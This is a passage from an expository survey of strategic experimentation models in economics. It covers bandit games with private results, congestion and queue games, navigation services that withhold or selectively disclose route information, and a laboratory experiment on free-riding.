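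With private results, this cannot be a pure-strategy equilibrium under the restriction on beliefs described below. If Ada were supposed to stop after a failure, Ben would take a second trial by her as proof that the first had succeeded, and he would try the option too. After failing, she expects to lose 0.56 points on a second trial. The information from that trial alone is worth only 0.44 points, but it is worth 0.61 if her trial also persuades Ben to explore. She would therefore try again, and Ben, anticipating this, could no longer treat her second trial as proof that the first had succeeded.

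Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, leaving aside borderline starting beliefs, the players make at least as many trials as they would if results were public. Ben cannot rule out that Ada has succeeded, so he is never more pessimistic than if he had seen her fail. The players also cannot encourage each other forever if the option is bad. Once Ben expects Ada to continue whether or not she has succeeded, he learns nothing from her choices, and his own failures eventually make him stop.

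At a slightly lower starting belief of 0.34, the same example has a simple equilibrium in which each player tries the option once. Suppose Ada goes first and fails, which lowers her belief to 0.205. Ben does not know this, so his belief is still 0.34. Because he could wait to see whether she continues, his own trial tells him something useful only if hers failed. This makes the trial less valuable to him, but it is still worthwhile at any belief above one third. If he also fails, both stop. Ada could try to bluff him into another trial, but her belief is now just below the encouragement cut-off, so bluffing would not benefit her.

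A planner would also want two trials here, because the planner's cut-off is 0.16. With public results, the players would stop after one.

### When secrecy leads to too much exploration

Privacy can also make the players explore more than a planner would want. Suppose a good option succeeds on 80% of trials and returns 2.5 points each time, and the players start at a belief of 0.385. A failure is now much stronger evidence, and a single one lowers the belief to 0.111. This is just below the planner's cut-off of 0.114, so a planner would stop, as would the players if results were public. But Ben cannot see that Ada has failed, so he makes a second trial that the planner would have avoided.

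Renault and colleagues prove that two players cannot do worse than this in a pure-strategy equilibrium with what they call reasonable beliefs. If a planner would stop after *n* failed trials, the players stop after at least *n* − 2 and at most 2*n*, provided a lone player would be willing to explore at the starting belief.

The lower limit holds because the players do not stop for good until their belief is below the encouragement cut-off. That cut-off is only slightly above the planner's, so two more failures are always enough to take the belief from the encouragement cut-off to below the planner's. The upper limit holds because no player explores below the encouragement cut-off, so each player's own failures make them stop after at most *n* trials, even if they learn nothing from the other. With more players, the upper limit is *n* times the number of players.

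Beliefs are reasonable in this sense if Ben sees Ada return to the safe option and concludes that her earlier trials failed. If she then tries the risky option again, he does not take that one trial as a sign of success. The restriction excludes the first of Heidhues and colleagues' two equilibria, in which he would take her return to the safe option as evidence that she had succeeded.

Without it, players can explore even more. In the December 2025 version, Renault and colleagues describe Nash equilibria with about 2.3 times the efficient number of trials. Both players keep experimenting for an agreed number of periods, even after they would have stopped alone, because only then will each find out whether the other has succeeded. If one stops early, the other uses the risky option forever, so the one who stopped learns nothing.

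Pure-strategy equilibria with reasonable beliefs do not always exist. When players are very patient and a good option is not almost certain to succeed on each trial, they have to randomize at some starting beliefs. Ada sometimes bluffs after a failure, and Ben sometimes believes her. In one such equilibrium, they make one, two or three trials before stopping, while a planner would want two and they would make one if results were public. The limits of *n* − 2 and 2*n* do not cover these mixed equilibria, but the players still never explore less than they would with public results.

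Players have to reason much more in this model than in the one with messages. To interpret Ada's latest choice, Ben has to consider how she interpreted his earlier choices, which depends on how she thought he had interpreted hers, and so on. Renault and colleagues consider a complete description of the equilibria infeasible.

These findings also depend on players choosing at fixed times. If players could switch between options as fast as they liked, they could bring back cheap talk by using brief switches as a code to tell each other their results, with almost no loss of payoff.

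## What congestion adds to the economists' account

Secrecy can increase exploration both on slot machines and on roads, but for different reasons. In the model of Renault and colleagues, a player gains by hiding a failure, because a partner who suspects a success may explore more. The player has no reason to hide a success, since the risky option's payoff doesn't depend on how many people use it. In the two-road model, a driver gains by hiding a success, because the others would crowd the good road if they knew about it.

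This difference determines whether players can tell one another what they found. Unverified messages work on the slot machines because a player who knows that the risky option is good has no reason to lie about it. On the roads, drivers have a reason to lie whatever they find. A driver who found the risky road good would want the others to think it bad and stay off it, while one who found it bad would want them to try it and leave the safe road emptier, so nobody should believe either report. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* avoids this problem by assuming that drivers report honestly or that the planner follows their trips by GPS.

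### One experimenter, for two reasons

In both the economists' models and congestion games, one player can explore while the rest wait. In a congestion game, a planner would also send only one driver to explore. The waste arises because no self-interested driver explores at many beliefs where a planner would send one.

With slot machines, one player explores alone only because the others prefer to wait. This is wasteful, since a planner would have everyone explore together.

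Drivers and slot-machine players also take turns exploring for different reasons. Slot-machine players who respond only to the current belief have to swap roles, because the player who will explore last would otherwise rest too early. In the two-road model, one trip completes the exploration, so nobody has to take over. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* also considers a long-run version in which the road's condition can change from day to day. Under the paper's assumptions about costs, a planner with full control over drivers sends exactly one of them on the day after the road was bad, to see whether it has improved. The planner can choose this driver at random each time.

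### Three effects of traffic

The temptation to wait for someone else's discovery exists in both kinds of model. Congestion adds three effects, which we can measure in the example with forty drivers:

- Experimenters who go at the same time delay one another. At a belief of 0.6, a second explorer adds an expected 60.5 minutes to the first one's trip.
- Other drivers crowd the good road once they know about it. The experimenter would save 49.1 minutes on the second trip if the discovery stayed secret, and saves only 26.4 if it does not.
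- Drivers who leave the safe road make it faster for those who stay. In the first round, this saves each of the other thirty-nine drivers one minute. In the second, after good news, it cuts the trip of the fourteen drivers still on the safe road from 50 minutes to 24.

Those fourteen drivers gain from the discovery without ever using the good road. On the slot machines, by contrast, a discovery is worth nothing to a player who stays on the safe option. The experimenter has no reason to count the others' gains, but a planner does. If the planner ignored the minute that each of the others saves in the first round, its cut-off would rise from about 0.05 to 0.08.

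### How much of the reward traffic takes away

The formulas for the full-information and private-information cut-offs differ in only one place. The private-information formula has *L*, the experimenter's travel time when alone on a good road, where the full-information formula has *G*, the average travel time once everyone knows the road is good. The cut-offs therefore differ only because other drivers make *G* longer than *L*.

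Suppose traffic slows neither road, so the safe road always takes 50 minutes and the risky road always takes 0.9 minutes if it is good and 150 if it is bad. A sole experimenter then loses nothing when the others learn the result, so *G* equals *L* and both cut-offs are 0.50. Drivers still free-ride under full information, with one exploring and thirty-nine waiting, and a planner would want someone to explore at any belief above 0.05.

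Publishing the result can no longer discourage the experimenter, and it prevents duplicated tests. At a belief of 0.54, all forty drivers would test the road if results were private, because they would not slow one another down. Their expected total time over the two rounds would be 3,719 minutes. If everyone hears the result, one driver tests the road and the expected total is 2,959 minutes.

At the other extreme, the safe road always takes 50 minutes, but each car on a good risky road still adds 0.9 minutes. If there are now sixty drivers and they know the risky road is good, they join it until it is almost as slow as the safe road. Fifty-five of them use it and take 49.5 minutes each, while the other five take 50. The risky road fills up in this way whenever there are more than about *S*₀/*L* drivers, which is 56 here. Learning that the road is good then saves each driver at most half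 a minute.

| Case | Share of the experimenter's second-trip saving lost to traffic | Cut-off, private information | Cut-off, full information | Planner's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic slows neither road, 40 drivers | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Traffic slows both roads, 40 drivers | 46% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Traffic slows only the risky road, 60 drivers | 99% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

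With sixty drivers, the full-information cut-off is almost exactly the belief at which the risky road looks as fast as the safe one today. Below that belief, practically nobody explores. The long-run version of the traffic model also has a safe road, with a constant daily travel time of *S*₀. With full information, each driver's total discounted travel time in that version is *S*₀/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight on the next day relative to today. This is the same total as for a driver who takes the safe road every day.

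These sixty drivers do not explore, but they are not free-riding either, because someone else's discovery would save each of them too little to be worth waiting for. The group could still benefit from the discovery if traffic were limited. If only twenty-eight drivers used the good road, each of them would need 25.2 minutes, and the group would save 694 minutes per round. Without a limit on traffic, congestion would eliminate nearly all of this saving. An untested road is therefore weak evidence of free-riding unless we also know that other drivers would have gained from a test.

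With congestion, selfish drivers can use uncertain roads too much as well as too little. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* contrasts this result with an earlier model in which travel times did not depend on traffic and selfish drivers always explored the uncertain road too little. A short-sighted driver in the paper's model ignores the delay left for later drivers, which fades on the safe road but persists or grows on a risky road in bad condition. Suppose a driver adds 2 minutes of delay, which halves each period on the safe road but grows by a fifth on the bad road. After three periods, 15 seconds remain on the safe road and about three and a half minutes on the bad one.

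### What more players do

On slot machines where one success settles the question, a larger group explores no more in total if players respond only to the current belief and switch roles finitely often, so each player explores less on average. Keller and Rady find a similar pattern when players do not discount the future. Adding players never makes any of them explore more at a given belief, and it makes each explore less at beliefs where they divide their effort between the two options.

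The effect of extra drivers depends on which road they slow down. The table gives the full-information cut-off for a driver who expects to be the only experimenter.

| Drivers | Traffic slows both roads | Traffic slows only the risky road |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

If traffic slows both roads, more drivers make the safe road worse, so a driver gives up less by exploring. If traffic slows only the risky road, additional drivers mainly reduce the experimenter's reward. The cut-offs for exploring assume that the drivers have settled who would do it. If each driver instead decides at random whether to explore, a larger group also makes each one more inclined to leave it to someone else.

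### Competing for the safe option

Most economic models of experimentation have no rivalry of this kind. *Experimentation with Congestion* (Thomas 2011), an early version of the 2021 article, adds rivalry over the safe option. Two players each have a risky slot machine, and they share one safe machine that only one of them can use at a time. A player who is using the safe machine keeps it until they choose to leave. The qualities of the two risky machines are independent, so the players cannot learn from each other's results.

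As before, the safe machine gives 10 points per second and a good risky one averages 25. Ada and Ben each start with a belief of 0.5 that their own risky machine is good. Suppose a player who moves to the safe machine can never go back.

- A player with no rival would explore for 119 seconds without a prize, until their belief fell to 0.233.
- A planner would have both explore for 136 seconds, until their beliefs fell to 0.205. The first to stop takes the safe machine away from the other, so the planner delays this.
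- In equilibrium, both try to take the safe machine after only 41 seconds, when their beliefs reach 0.40.

Whoever loses the race must use their own risky machine for the rest of the game. Below a belief of 0.40, the risky machine is worth less than the safe one. If Ben planned to move to the safe machine at 0.30, Ada would move just before him, so he would plan to move earlier still. They would keep moving their plans earlier until they reached 0.40, where being left with the risky machine is no worse than having the safe one. A player who cares only about the present would also switch at 0.40, so competition removes all the extra exploration that patience would otherwise justify.

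If players can leave the safe machine and return to their own, occupying it has an additional value. While Ada sits on it, Ben has to keep exploring. If he succeeds, he will never want the safe machine again, and Ada can go back to exploring with a secure fallback. Let *p* be her belief about her own machine, *q* the belief about Ben's, and *v*(*p*) what a player without a rival would expect per second. The safe machine is then worth

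10 + *q* × λ/(λ + *r*) × [*v*(*p*) − 10]

points per second to her. The fraction is the chance that a good machine pays a prize before the game ends, which is 0.545 here.

When both beliefs are 0.401, this comes to 10.37. Ada's own machine averages 10.02, slightly more than the safe payoff of 10, so a short-sighted player without a rival would stay on it. But if Ben is about to take the safe machine, Ada prefers to take it first. Under the formulas in Thomas's early version, two players with the same belief both try to take the safe machine when that belief is about 0.401.

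The loser then has to explore far longer than a player alone would. If Ben loses and gets no prize, Ada returns to her own machine only after about five and a half minutes, when the belief about his machine has fallen to 0.02. Most games would end before then. Ben is by then so unlikely to succeed that holding the safe machine is worth hardly more than 10 points per second to Ada, so she leaves it even though he will keep it for good.

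Thomas finds that when one player is more optimistic than the other, but their beliefs are close enough for them to compete, the more optimistic player takes the shared safe option first. Congestion therefore makes one player interrupt their exploration early and the other explore for too long. In the published article, Thomas calls the benefit of occupying the safe option a strategic option value. This benefit makes the safe option more attractive than it would be without competition or if players could not switch back.

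Like the road game, this model has crowding and relief at the safe option, but it has no crowding at the good option and no information externality. Ben's success helps Ada by removing a competitor, much as good news helps the fourteen drivers who stay on the safe road. But crowding at the safe option discourages exploration in this model, because there is only one safe place and somebody else may take it. In the road game it encourages exploration, because drivers can always return to the safe road and put up with the traffic.

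The value of holding that place depends on the chance that the rival will stop wanting it. Thomas (2020), in *Stopping with congestion and private payoffs*, studies a version in which players see each other's choices but not the results, so neither can be certain that the other is still competing.

### Learning from a queue

*Strategic Experimentation in Queues* (Cripps and Thomas, 2014) combines both externalities. One person arrives in each period and can join a queue or leave for a safe alternative. A good server serves one or more people in a period with probability α, and a bad server never serves anyone. People can watch the queue only after they arrive.

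Each person in a queue delays those behind. Suppose being served is worth 2, the alternative is worth 1, α is one half, and a delay of one period reduces a reward's value by 5%. Each extra person ahead then lowers the value of a place in a good queue by about 5%. Nobody would join in fourteenth place or later, even if they knew the server was good. As drivers do on a good road, people join too readily because they ignore the delay they cause to later arrivals.

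Cripps and Thomas prove that when people are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which only the person at the front of the queue experiments. Someone who arrives at an empty queue waits a set number of periods for the first service and gives up if none comes. The people behind leave when the person at the front does. If that person stays longer than the set time, they conclude that he or she has already seen somebody served. Arrival order therefore determines who explores, a question that forty identical drivers cannot settle as easily.

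Free-riders also lose time, because they have to stand in the queue to see what the person at the front does. They lose less than that person because they arrived later, but they have more people ahead of them if the server turns out to be good.

The effect of good news also depends on the experimenter's position. Later arrivals cannot delay the person at the front, so that person loses nothing by sharing the discovery. If the discoverer of a good road could always drive ahead of the traffic, publishing the result would not raise the cut-off either. Congestion caused by sharing a discovery therefore discourages exploration only when it delays the experimenter.

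The queue also affects how long the person at the front is willing to wait. If a good server is fast, its queue is often empty, so arriving at an empty queue is evidence that the server is good. When α is above two thirds, the first person waits at least as long as someone deciding alone from the original belief. If a good server is slow, it usually has a long queue, so an empty one is evidence that the server is bad. When α is below about 0.38, the first person waits no longer than someone deciding alone would.

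Slow service has an advantage, though, because a long queue preserves what people have learned. When a queue empties, as it often does when service is fast, that knowledge is lost and the next arrival has to start again. Cripps and Thomas find that people explore less when service is slow than when it is fast, but what they learn lasts much longer, and the outcome can be close to efficient.

People can also abandon a good server. If α is one half and the person at the front gives up after four periods, there is a one in sixteen chance that a good server will have served nobody by then. Everyone behind then leaves too. *Strategic experimentation in queues* (Cripps and Thomas, 2019) shows that such mass exits typically occur even when the server is good. A team that wanted the best average outcome would instead let a fixed number of people join and wait until served, and send everyone else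 away. If the server were bad, those few would wait forever, but their loss would be negligible when averaged over endless arrivals.

Cripps and Thomas suggest that firms researching closely related technologies face the same two externalities. One firm's success shows the others that the field is worth pursuing, but each additional competitor makes a patent less valuable. A successful firm may then lose some of its reward to the firms that follow, like the first driver on a good road but unlike the person at the front of a queue.

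## Withholding information to reward the explorer

A driver who finds a good road loses some of the reward once others hear of it and start using it. A navigation service that knows the result can limit traffic on that road by telling only some of the other drivers. This is called partial information, and it falls between telling everyone and leaving the result with the driver who found it.

*Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* works out the best advice of this kind for the two-road model. The planner first announces to all the drivers the rule it will follow. It then picks one driver at random to test the risky road, learns the result, and tells each of the other thirty-nine which road to take in round two. Each driver hears only their own advice.

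### When drivers will follow the advice

Let *x* be the number of drivers, including the experimenter, who use the risky road in round two if it is good. Suppose the planner sends everyone to the safe road if the risky road is bad. The advice is incentive compatible if it meets three conditions.

- The experimenter must gain. If the chosen driver refuses, nobody learns anything and everyone spends 2*F* on the safe road, so exploring must not take longer than that: μ + β*Lx* + (1 − β)*F* ≤ 2*F*.
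- Drivers told to take the risky road must prefer it. Under this rule the advice proves that the road is good, so the condition is *Lx* ≤ *S*₀ + *S*₁(*N* − *x* + 1).
- Drivers told to take the safe road must prefer it. They cannot tell whether the risky road is bad or the planner is keeping it for others. If *q* is their belief that it is good, they obey when *q*[*S*₀ + *S*₁(*N* − *x*)] + (1 − *q*)*F* ≤ *qL*(*x* + 1) + (1 − *q*)*H*.

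Bayes' rule gives *q*. If the road is bad, all *N* − 1 of the other drivers hear "safe", and if it is good, only *N* − *x* of them do. Therefore

*q* = β(*N* − *x*) / (β(*N* − *x*) + (1 − β)(*N* − 1)).

### Nineteen drivers on a good road

A belief of 0.55 among the forty drivers is above the private-information cut-off of 0.50 but below the full-information cut-off of 0.57, so nobody would explore if everyone were going to hear the result.

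The experimenter expects to spend 68.0 minutes in round one. If the road turns out to be bad, the experimenter takes the safe road in round two for 50 minutes, which adds 0.45 × 50 = 22.5 minutes to the expected total. If the road is good and *x* drivers share it, round two adds 0.55 × 0.9*x* minutes. The total stays within 100 minutes as long as *x* is at most 19.2, so the planner can put up to nineteen drivers on a good road.

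The other drivers will obey because they expect a shorter trip if they do. Those told to take the risky road need 17.1 minutes there and would need 32 on the safe one. Those told to take the safe road lower their belief that the risky road is fast from 0.55 to 0.40, so they expect to spend about 42 minutes if they obey and 98 if they try the risky road.

| Arrangement at a belief of 0.55 | Drivers on the risky road in round two, if good | Experimenter's expected total (minutes) | Group's expected total (minutes) |
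|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | nobody explores | – | 4,000 |
| Private information | 1 | 91.0 | 3,930.5 |
| Best advice | 19 | 99.9 | 3,415.7 |
| Social optimum | 24 | 102.4 | 3,392.9 |

The best advice achieves 96% of the possible saving. Sending a driver down a bad road to relieve the safe one would not improve on this. It would make exploring slightly more attractive and so allow another driver on a good road, but it would add an expected 27 minutes to the group's total, and extra drivers on the good road could save at most 23.

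The limit on *x* rises quickly with the drivers' belief. The planner can put three drivers on a good road at a belief of 0.51, eleven at 0.53, and the ideal twenty-four from about 0.56. Below 0.50 advice is useless, because even having a good road to oneself would not justify the test.

In Tavafoghi and Teneketzis's model, the planner already knows the road's condition, so there is no experimenter to reward. Advice still helps because informed drivers overreact. When one road is better, selfish drivers shift towards it twice as strongly as would be best for the group. In the single-round version, full disclosure and complete silence therefore lead to the same average outcome. Private advice can achieve the ideal split if the road's condition is uncertain enough relative to the expected difference between the roads. For the forty drivers, correcting this overreaction would mean putting twenty-four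 on a good road instead of twenty-six. The planner keeps another five off the good road only to reward the experimenter.

### Broken promises, leaks and unequal shares

Once the experimenter has reported a good road, the planner has a reason to break its promise. Sending twenty-four drivers there instead of nineteen would save the group another 41.5 minutes. But if the chosen driver anticipated this, they would expect to spend 102.4 minutes and would refuse to explore. The model assumes that the planner can commit to its rule in advance. A real service would have to earn drivers' trust by repeatedly keeping some of them off good roads.

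Those drivers also have a reason to look for the news elsewhere. When the road is good, twenty-one drivers spend 31 minutes on the safe road, and any one of them who found out and switched would need only 18. The planner can allow for leaks it can predict. If five drivers had another source, it would advise thirteen others to take the good road instead of eighteen, and nineteen drivers, including the experimenter, would still take it. But if more than eighteen of the others were going to find out on their own, the road would be too crowded to reward the experimenter, and nobody would explore.

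The gains are also uneven. Over the two rounds, the experimenter can expect to save six seconds and each of the other drivers about 15 minutes. The scheme is fair before the experimenter is chosen, because the choice is random and every driver expects to spend 85.4 minutes, but it may seem less fair to an experimenter who has just spent two and a half hours on a bad road.

### Paying the experimenter instead

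A payment could also induce a driver to experiment, without any secret that might leak. Under full information, an experimenter at a belief of 0.55 expects to spend about 103.5 minutes, so a payment worth 3.5 minutes would be enough. The group's expected total would then be 3,398.4 minutes, 17 fewer than under the best advice.

Adding a toll would achieve the social optimum. Suppose everyone hears the result, and every driver except the experimenter must pay a toll worth 4 minutes to use the good road in round two. Twenty-four drivers then use it. The experimenter needs a payment worth only 2.4 minutes, and if the road is good, the toll raises 92 minutes' worth from the other twenty-three.

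Payments also work at beliefs where advice cannot. At a belief of 0.3, an experimenter needs compensation worth about 47 minutes if twenty-four drivers will use the road once it proves good. The test saves each of the other drivers an expected 9 minutes, and they could cover the payment by each contributing the equivalent of 1.2 minutes.

These sums assume that all drivers value their time equally and that somebody can collect the money. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* points out that navigation services seldom charge their users and that billing drivers for their choice of road would be complicated. Information schemes need no budget, and Tavafoghi and Teneketzis likewise recommend them where tolls are hard to use.

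### When traffic reveals the secret

With only two rounds, drivers have no time to act on what they learn from the traffic. They do in the long-run version of the model, where the risky road can change overnight and the safe road always takes the same time.

For example, suppose the safe road takes 40 minutes. The risky road takes 1 minute per car when good and 51 when bad. A good road has a 98% chance of staying good the next day, and a bad one has a 20% chance of becoming good. Drivers therefore expect the risky road to take 2 minutes per car after a good day and 41 after a bad day.

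As before, a planner with full control would send one driver after a bad day. After a good day, it would send ten of the forty. Those ten would each expect a 20-minute trip, which saves the group 200 minutes a day. An eleventh driver would save 18 minutes but delay the other ten by 20 minutes in total.

Self-interested drivers would not stick to this plan. Suppose the planner learns on Monday that the road has become good and sends ten drivers down it on Tuesday. The drivers on the safe road notice that there are thirty of them instead of thirty-nine, and work out that Monday's news was good. If they obeyed, they could expect to spend 40 minutes on Wednesday and every day after that until the road turned bad, which takes 50 days on average. A driver who switched on Wednesday would expect a trip of about 23 minutes.

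The paper repairs the plan by changing how many drivers use the road once the secret is out:

- After a bad day, the planner still sends one driver, chosen at random from all forty.
- After the first good day, it sends ten, as before. The others have not yet had a chance to notice.
- After two or more good days in a row, it sends just enough drivers to make the road unattractive to those left on the safe one.

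The planner rewards the experimenter by letting drivers already on a good road keep their places for as long as it stays good. The experimenter accepts an expected loss of one minute today for a 20% chance of getting such a place.

The planner also threatens to share all its information with every driver from then on if anyone disobeys. Crowding would then cancel out the benefit of a good road, and each driver would expect to spend 40 minutes a day forever. No harsher threat could work, because any driver can always take the safe road. But carrying out the threat would also punish the thirty-nine drivers who obeyed, so a planner who cared about their travel times would not want to do it. In practice, one driver missing a turn by mistake could also end the scheme.

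### Patient and impatient drivers

The number of drivers the planner has to let onto the good road depends on how patient the drivers are. We can calculate the smallest number that works in the example from the paper's condition for obedience.

| Weight on the next day (δ) | Drivers on the risky road after two or more good days | Group's expected saving that day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 38 |
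| 0.9 | 18 | 72 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 200 |

Impatient drivers will stay on the safe road only if the other road is almost as slow, so most of the benefit disappears. Patient drivers are willing to wait, because the next bad day ends everyone's claim to a place and gives each driver a new chance at one. A driver who disobeyed would trigger full disclosure and lose that chance. The paper proves that, as δ approaches 1, travel time under the repaired scheme approaches the social optimum, provided the road can change from good to bad and back.

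For very small δ, the repaired scheme is the best one in which the planner always keeps exploring and bases its advice only on the last two days. For δ up to one half, the best such scheme is either this one or a version with one more driver after the first good day and one fewer later. The paper does not establish which scheme is best for δ between one half and the limit of 1.

The argument for a single experimenter has the same limit. In the example, if the planner sent two drivers after a bad day, each would expect to spend 82 minutes that day. When δ is one half, a driver who refused and faced full disclosure forever would spend a discounted total of only 80 minutes, so neither would agree to go. When δ is 0.9, that total rises to 400 minutes, and the argument no longer rules out two experimenters.

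A second experimenter adds no information, but could make disobedience less attractive or make traffic after bad days look more like traffic after good ones. Either effect might let the planner put fewer drivers on a good road. The paper states at one point that the best scheme in the long-run model uses only one experimenter, but proves this only for δ up to one half.

### Users who never come back

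All these schemes reward experimenters on later trips. Drivers who use a road only once, or who care only about today, have no reason to explore for such a reward. They will explore only if they think it is worthwhile today, so the planner has to influence what they believe.

*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies users who arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Each option has a fixed but unknown payoff, and only the planner sees what earlier users received. These users cannot free-ride by waiting, because each chooses only once. They still explore too little, because none of them cares about later users.

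In the paper's example, option A's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and option B's anywhere from −5 to 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first user chooses A. If the planner published the result, the second user would try B only if A's payoff was below 0, which has a one-in-six chance. Otherwise, every later user would choose A too.

Suppose the planner instead recommends B to the second user whenever A's payoff was less than 1. On hearing this recommendation, the user knows only that A's payoff lies between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. B also averages 0, so the user is willing to try it. This doubles the chance of exploration to one in three.

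The planner can persuade the third user to test B at higher payoffs of A. It recommends B if the second user found it better than A, or if A paid slightly more than 1 and nobody has tried B yet. The user cannot tell these cases apart, and the chance that B has already proved better makes up for the chance of having to test it. Kremer and colleagues calculate that the planner can extend the test to any payoff of A up to 3.23, but they appear to overlook that B proves better than A only half the time when the second user tests it. Correcting for this lowers the limit to 2.46. The limit rises to 3.57 for the fourth user and 4.45 for the fifth, and the sixth will test B in all the remaining cases.

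Kremer and colleagues prove that this pattern is optimal. The planner explores first where A did worst, because users lose least from those tests, and uses each discovery to make later recommendations more credible. The number of users who explore stays within a fixed limit however many arrive, so the average loss per user shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of users.

The planner does better still if users do not know their place in line. A user who is equally likely to be anywhere in the line wants what is best for the average user, as the planner does. If drivers know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour, the planner's best scheme is to ask only the first driver in each period to explore. The scheme works better the less precisely drivers know their place.

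Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Incentives for Social Learning*, find a similar pattern for new products. Under the best policy, the service rarely recommends a product it has no good news about just after release, when users would not believe that it had learned much. It makes such recommendations more often as time passes, and stops once its estimate of the product's quality falls low enough.

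Kremer and colleagues report that the president of the navigation service Waze admitted that the company sometimes recommended a route because it had no information about that route. They warn that Waze must be careful how often it "sacrifices" drivers this way, or it will lose them. In their model, following a recommendation is never a mistake given what the user knows, but some users would have chosen differently if they had known what the planner knew.

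This kind of persuasion works only if the planner knows something about the familiar option that the user doesn't. Kremer and colleagues note that it fails if A's reward can never be lower than B's average. In the two-road model, everyone knows how long the safe road takes, and the planner starts out knowing no more about the risky road than the drivers do, so no advice could persuade a short-sighted driver to test the risky road, though a payment could. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a planner with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second user and leave the advice to everyone else unchanged.

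### Revealing travel times only when it helps

The planner again has private information when past traffic affects today's travel times and only the planner observes that traffic. *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Li and Duan, 2023) studies this case with one safe road, several risky ones and a short-sighted driver arriving in each period. Depending on their beliefs, such drivers explore too little or too much, so neither sharing the information nor withholding it works in every case.

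If the service publishes everything, long-run delay can be at least 1/(1 − ρ) times the lowest possible, where ρ is the weight on the next period relative to the current one. Hiding everything can be even worse. Suppose a risky road has a very long delay that will clear by the next period, while the safe road is empty. A driver who knows only that risky roads are usually good will take the risky road. As the delay there grows, the ratio of long-run delay to the lowest possible grows without limit.

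Li and Duan therefore propose selective disclosure. The service always recommends the road that is best in the long run. It hides current travel times unless it is recommending the safe road to a driver who would otherwise take a risky one. In the example, the driver sees the delay on the risky road and takes the safe one.

With selective disclosure, the ratio of the cost to the lowest possible cost is at most 1/(1 − ρ/2), which is always below 2. When ρ is 0.99, this bound is 1.98, whereas the ratio is at least 100 if the service publishes everything. Some waste remains because drivers who see the travel times may still crowd onto a risky road when avoiding it for one period would help all later drivers. In simulations with two risky roads, selective disclosure reduced the average ratio from more than 10 to less than 2.

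The scheme relies on uninformed drivers following advice to explore. They may not, because when risky roads are usually good, uninformed drivers in the same model ignore advice to take the safe road.

Drivers can also check a competing app. The 2025 paper, *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, models this by assuming that only a share φ of drivers rely on a single app. If a driver arrives in every period, the bound becomes the larger of 1/(1 − ρ/2) and 1/(1 − (1 − φ)ρ). It stays below 2 as long as at least half of the drivers rely on a single app. If only a fifth do and ρ is 0.99, it rises to 4.8. The same paper extends selective disclosure to journeys with several such choices in a row.

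### Many short-sighted drivers at once

When many drivers set out together, a service can treat them differently. In the 2024 model of Li and Duan, publishing everything can at least double the long-run cost, and hiding everything can again be arbitrarily inefficient. Giving each driver a definite recommendation does no better in this model. A driver told to take a risky road learns only that the service is sending at least one driver there, which reveals almost nothing when there are many drivers. In the two-road model, by contrast, the same advice in round two proves that the road is good.

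In Li and Duan's solution, the service divides the drivers at random into two groups. It gives one group no information and each driver in the other a random recommendation, with probabilities that depend on how hazardous the risky roads look. It sets these probabilities so that a recommended road is more likely to look safe than hazardous, which gives drivers a reason to obey. But it still sends some drivers down roads that look hazardous, so it continues to learn about those roads. It adjusts the group sizes to bring the number of drivers on each road close to the ideal.

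The long-run cost is then less than 5/4 of the lowest possible. This bound falls as the number of risky roads grows, to about 1.1 with four.

Li and Duan also simulated holiday traffic from the Palace Museum to the National Stadium in Beijing, using Baidu Maps data on three partly overlapping routes. Over about two and a half hours, the cost was less than 5% above the optimum under their scheme, about 90% above it under short-sighted routing and about 125% above it when drivers had no information. Li and Duan assumed that drivers would obey the scheme.

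Li and Duan prove that no scheme based on information alone can improve on their worst-case guarantee. In the worst case, the risky roads are faster than the safe one even when they are in bad condition, so all the drivers want to use them. The service cannot change that by sharing or withholding information, but a toll could.

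## Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can set each player's costs, work out what self-interested players should do, and see whether people do it. In the simplest test, two players have different safe options, so it is clear which of them should explore.

### When one partner has more to lose

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) ran a test of this kind with 52 students, who played in pairs. The risky option was to draw three balls from an urn of 100 red and blue balls, replacing each ball before the next draw. Each red ball paid $5. Nobody knew how many balls were red, but the mix stayed the same for two periods, and both partners saw the result of any draws in the first. The safe option paid one partner $8 per period and the other either $4 or $12, and both partners knew these amounts. Players then moved to a new urn and a newly drawn partner, for 20 rounds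 in all, and were paid for one round chosen at random.

If all mixes are equally likely, three draws pay $7.50 on average. In the first period, a player with a safe option of $4 should draw and one with $12 should not, whatever the partner does. For an $8 player, the best choice depends on the partner. Drawing loses an average of 50 cents in the first period but gains an average of $1.25 in the second, because the player can draw again after seeing two or three red balls. If the partner is drawing anyway, the player's own three draws add only 14 cents on average in the second period. The $8 player should therefore explore with a $12 partner and free-ride on a $4 partner.

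| Player's safe pay | Partner's safe pay | Best choice in the first period | Average loss from the other choice | Share who explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Explore | $3.75 | 95% |
| $8 | $4 | Free-ride | $0.36 | 22% |
| $8 | $12 | Explore | $0.75 | 47% |
| $12 | $8 | Stay safe | $4.34 | 2% |

Players rarely made the expensive mistakes, but $8 players paired with a $12 player explored less than half the time. In just over half of those pairs, neither player explored.

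The best evidence of free-riding is that $8 players explored 47% of the time with a $12 partner but only 22% with a $4 partner. They gave up the same safe pay by exploring in both cases, and only the partner's likely choice differed. Boyce and colleagues also report that when exactly one partner explored, it was the predicted one at least 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because $4 players almost always explored and $12 players almost never did. The figure would still have been 96% or 97% if $8 players had ignored their partners and explored 35% of the time with either.

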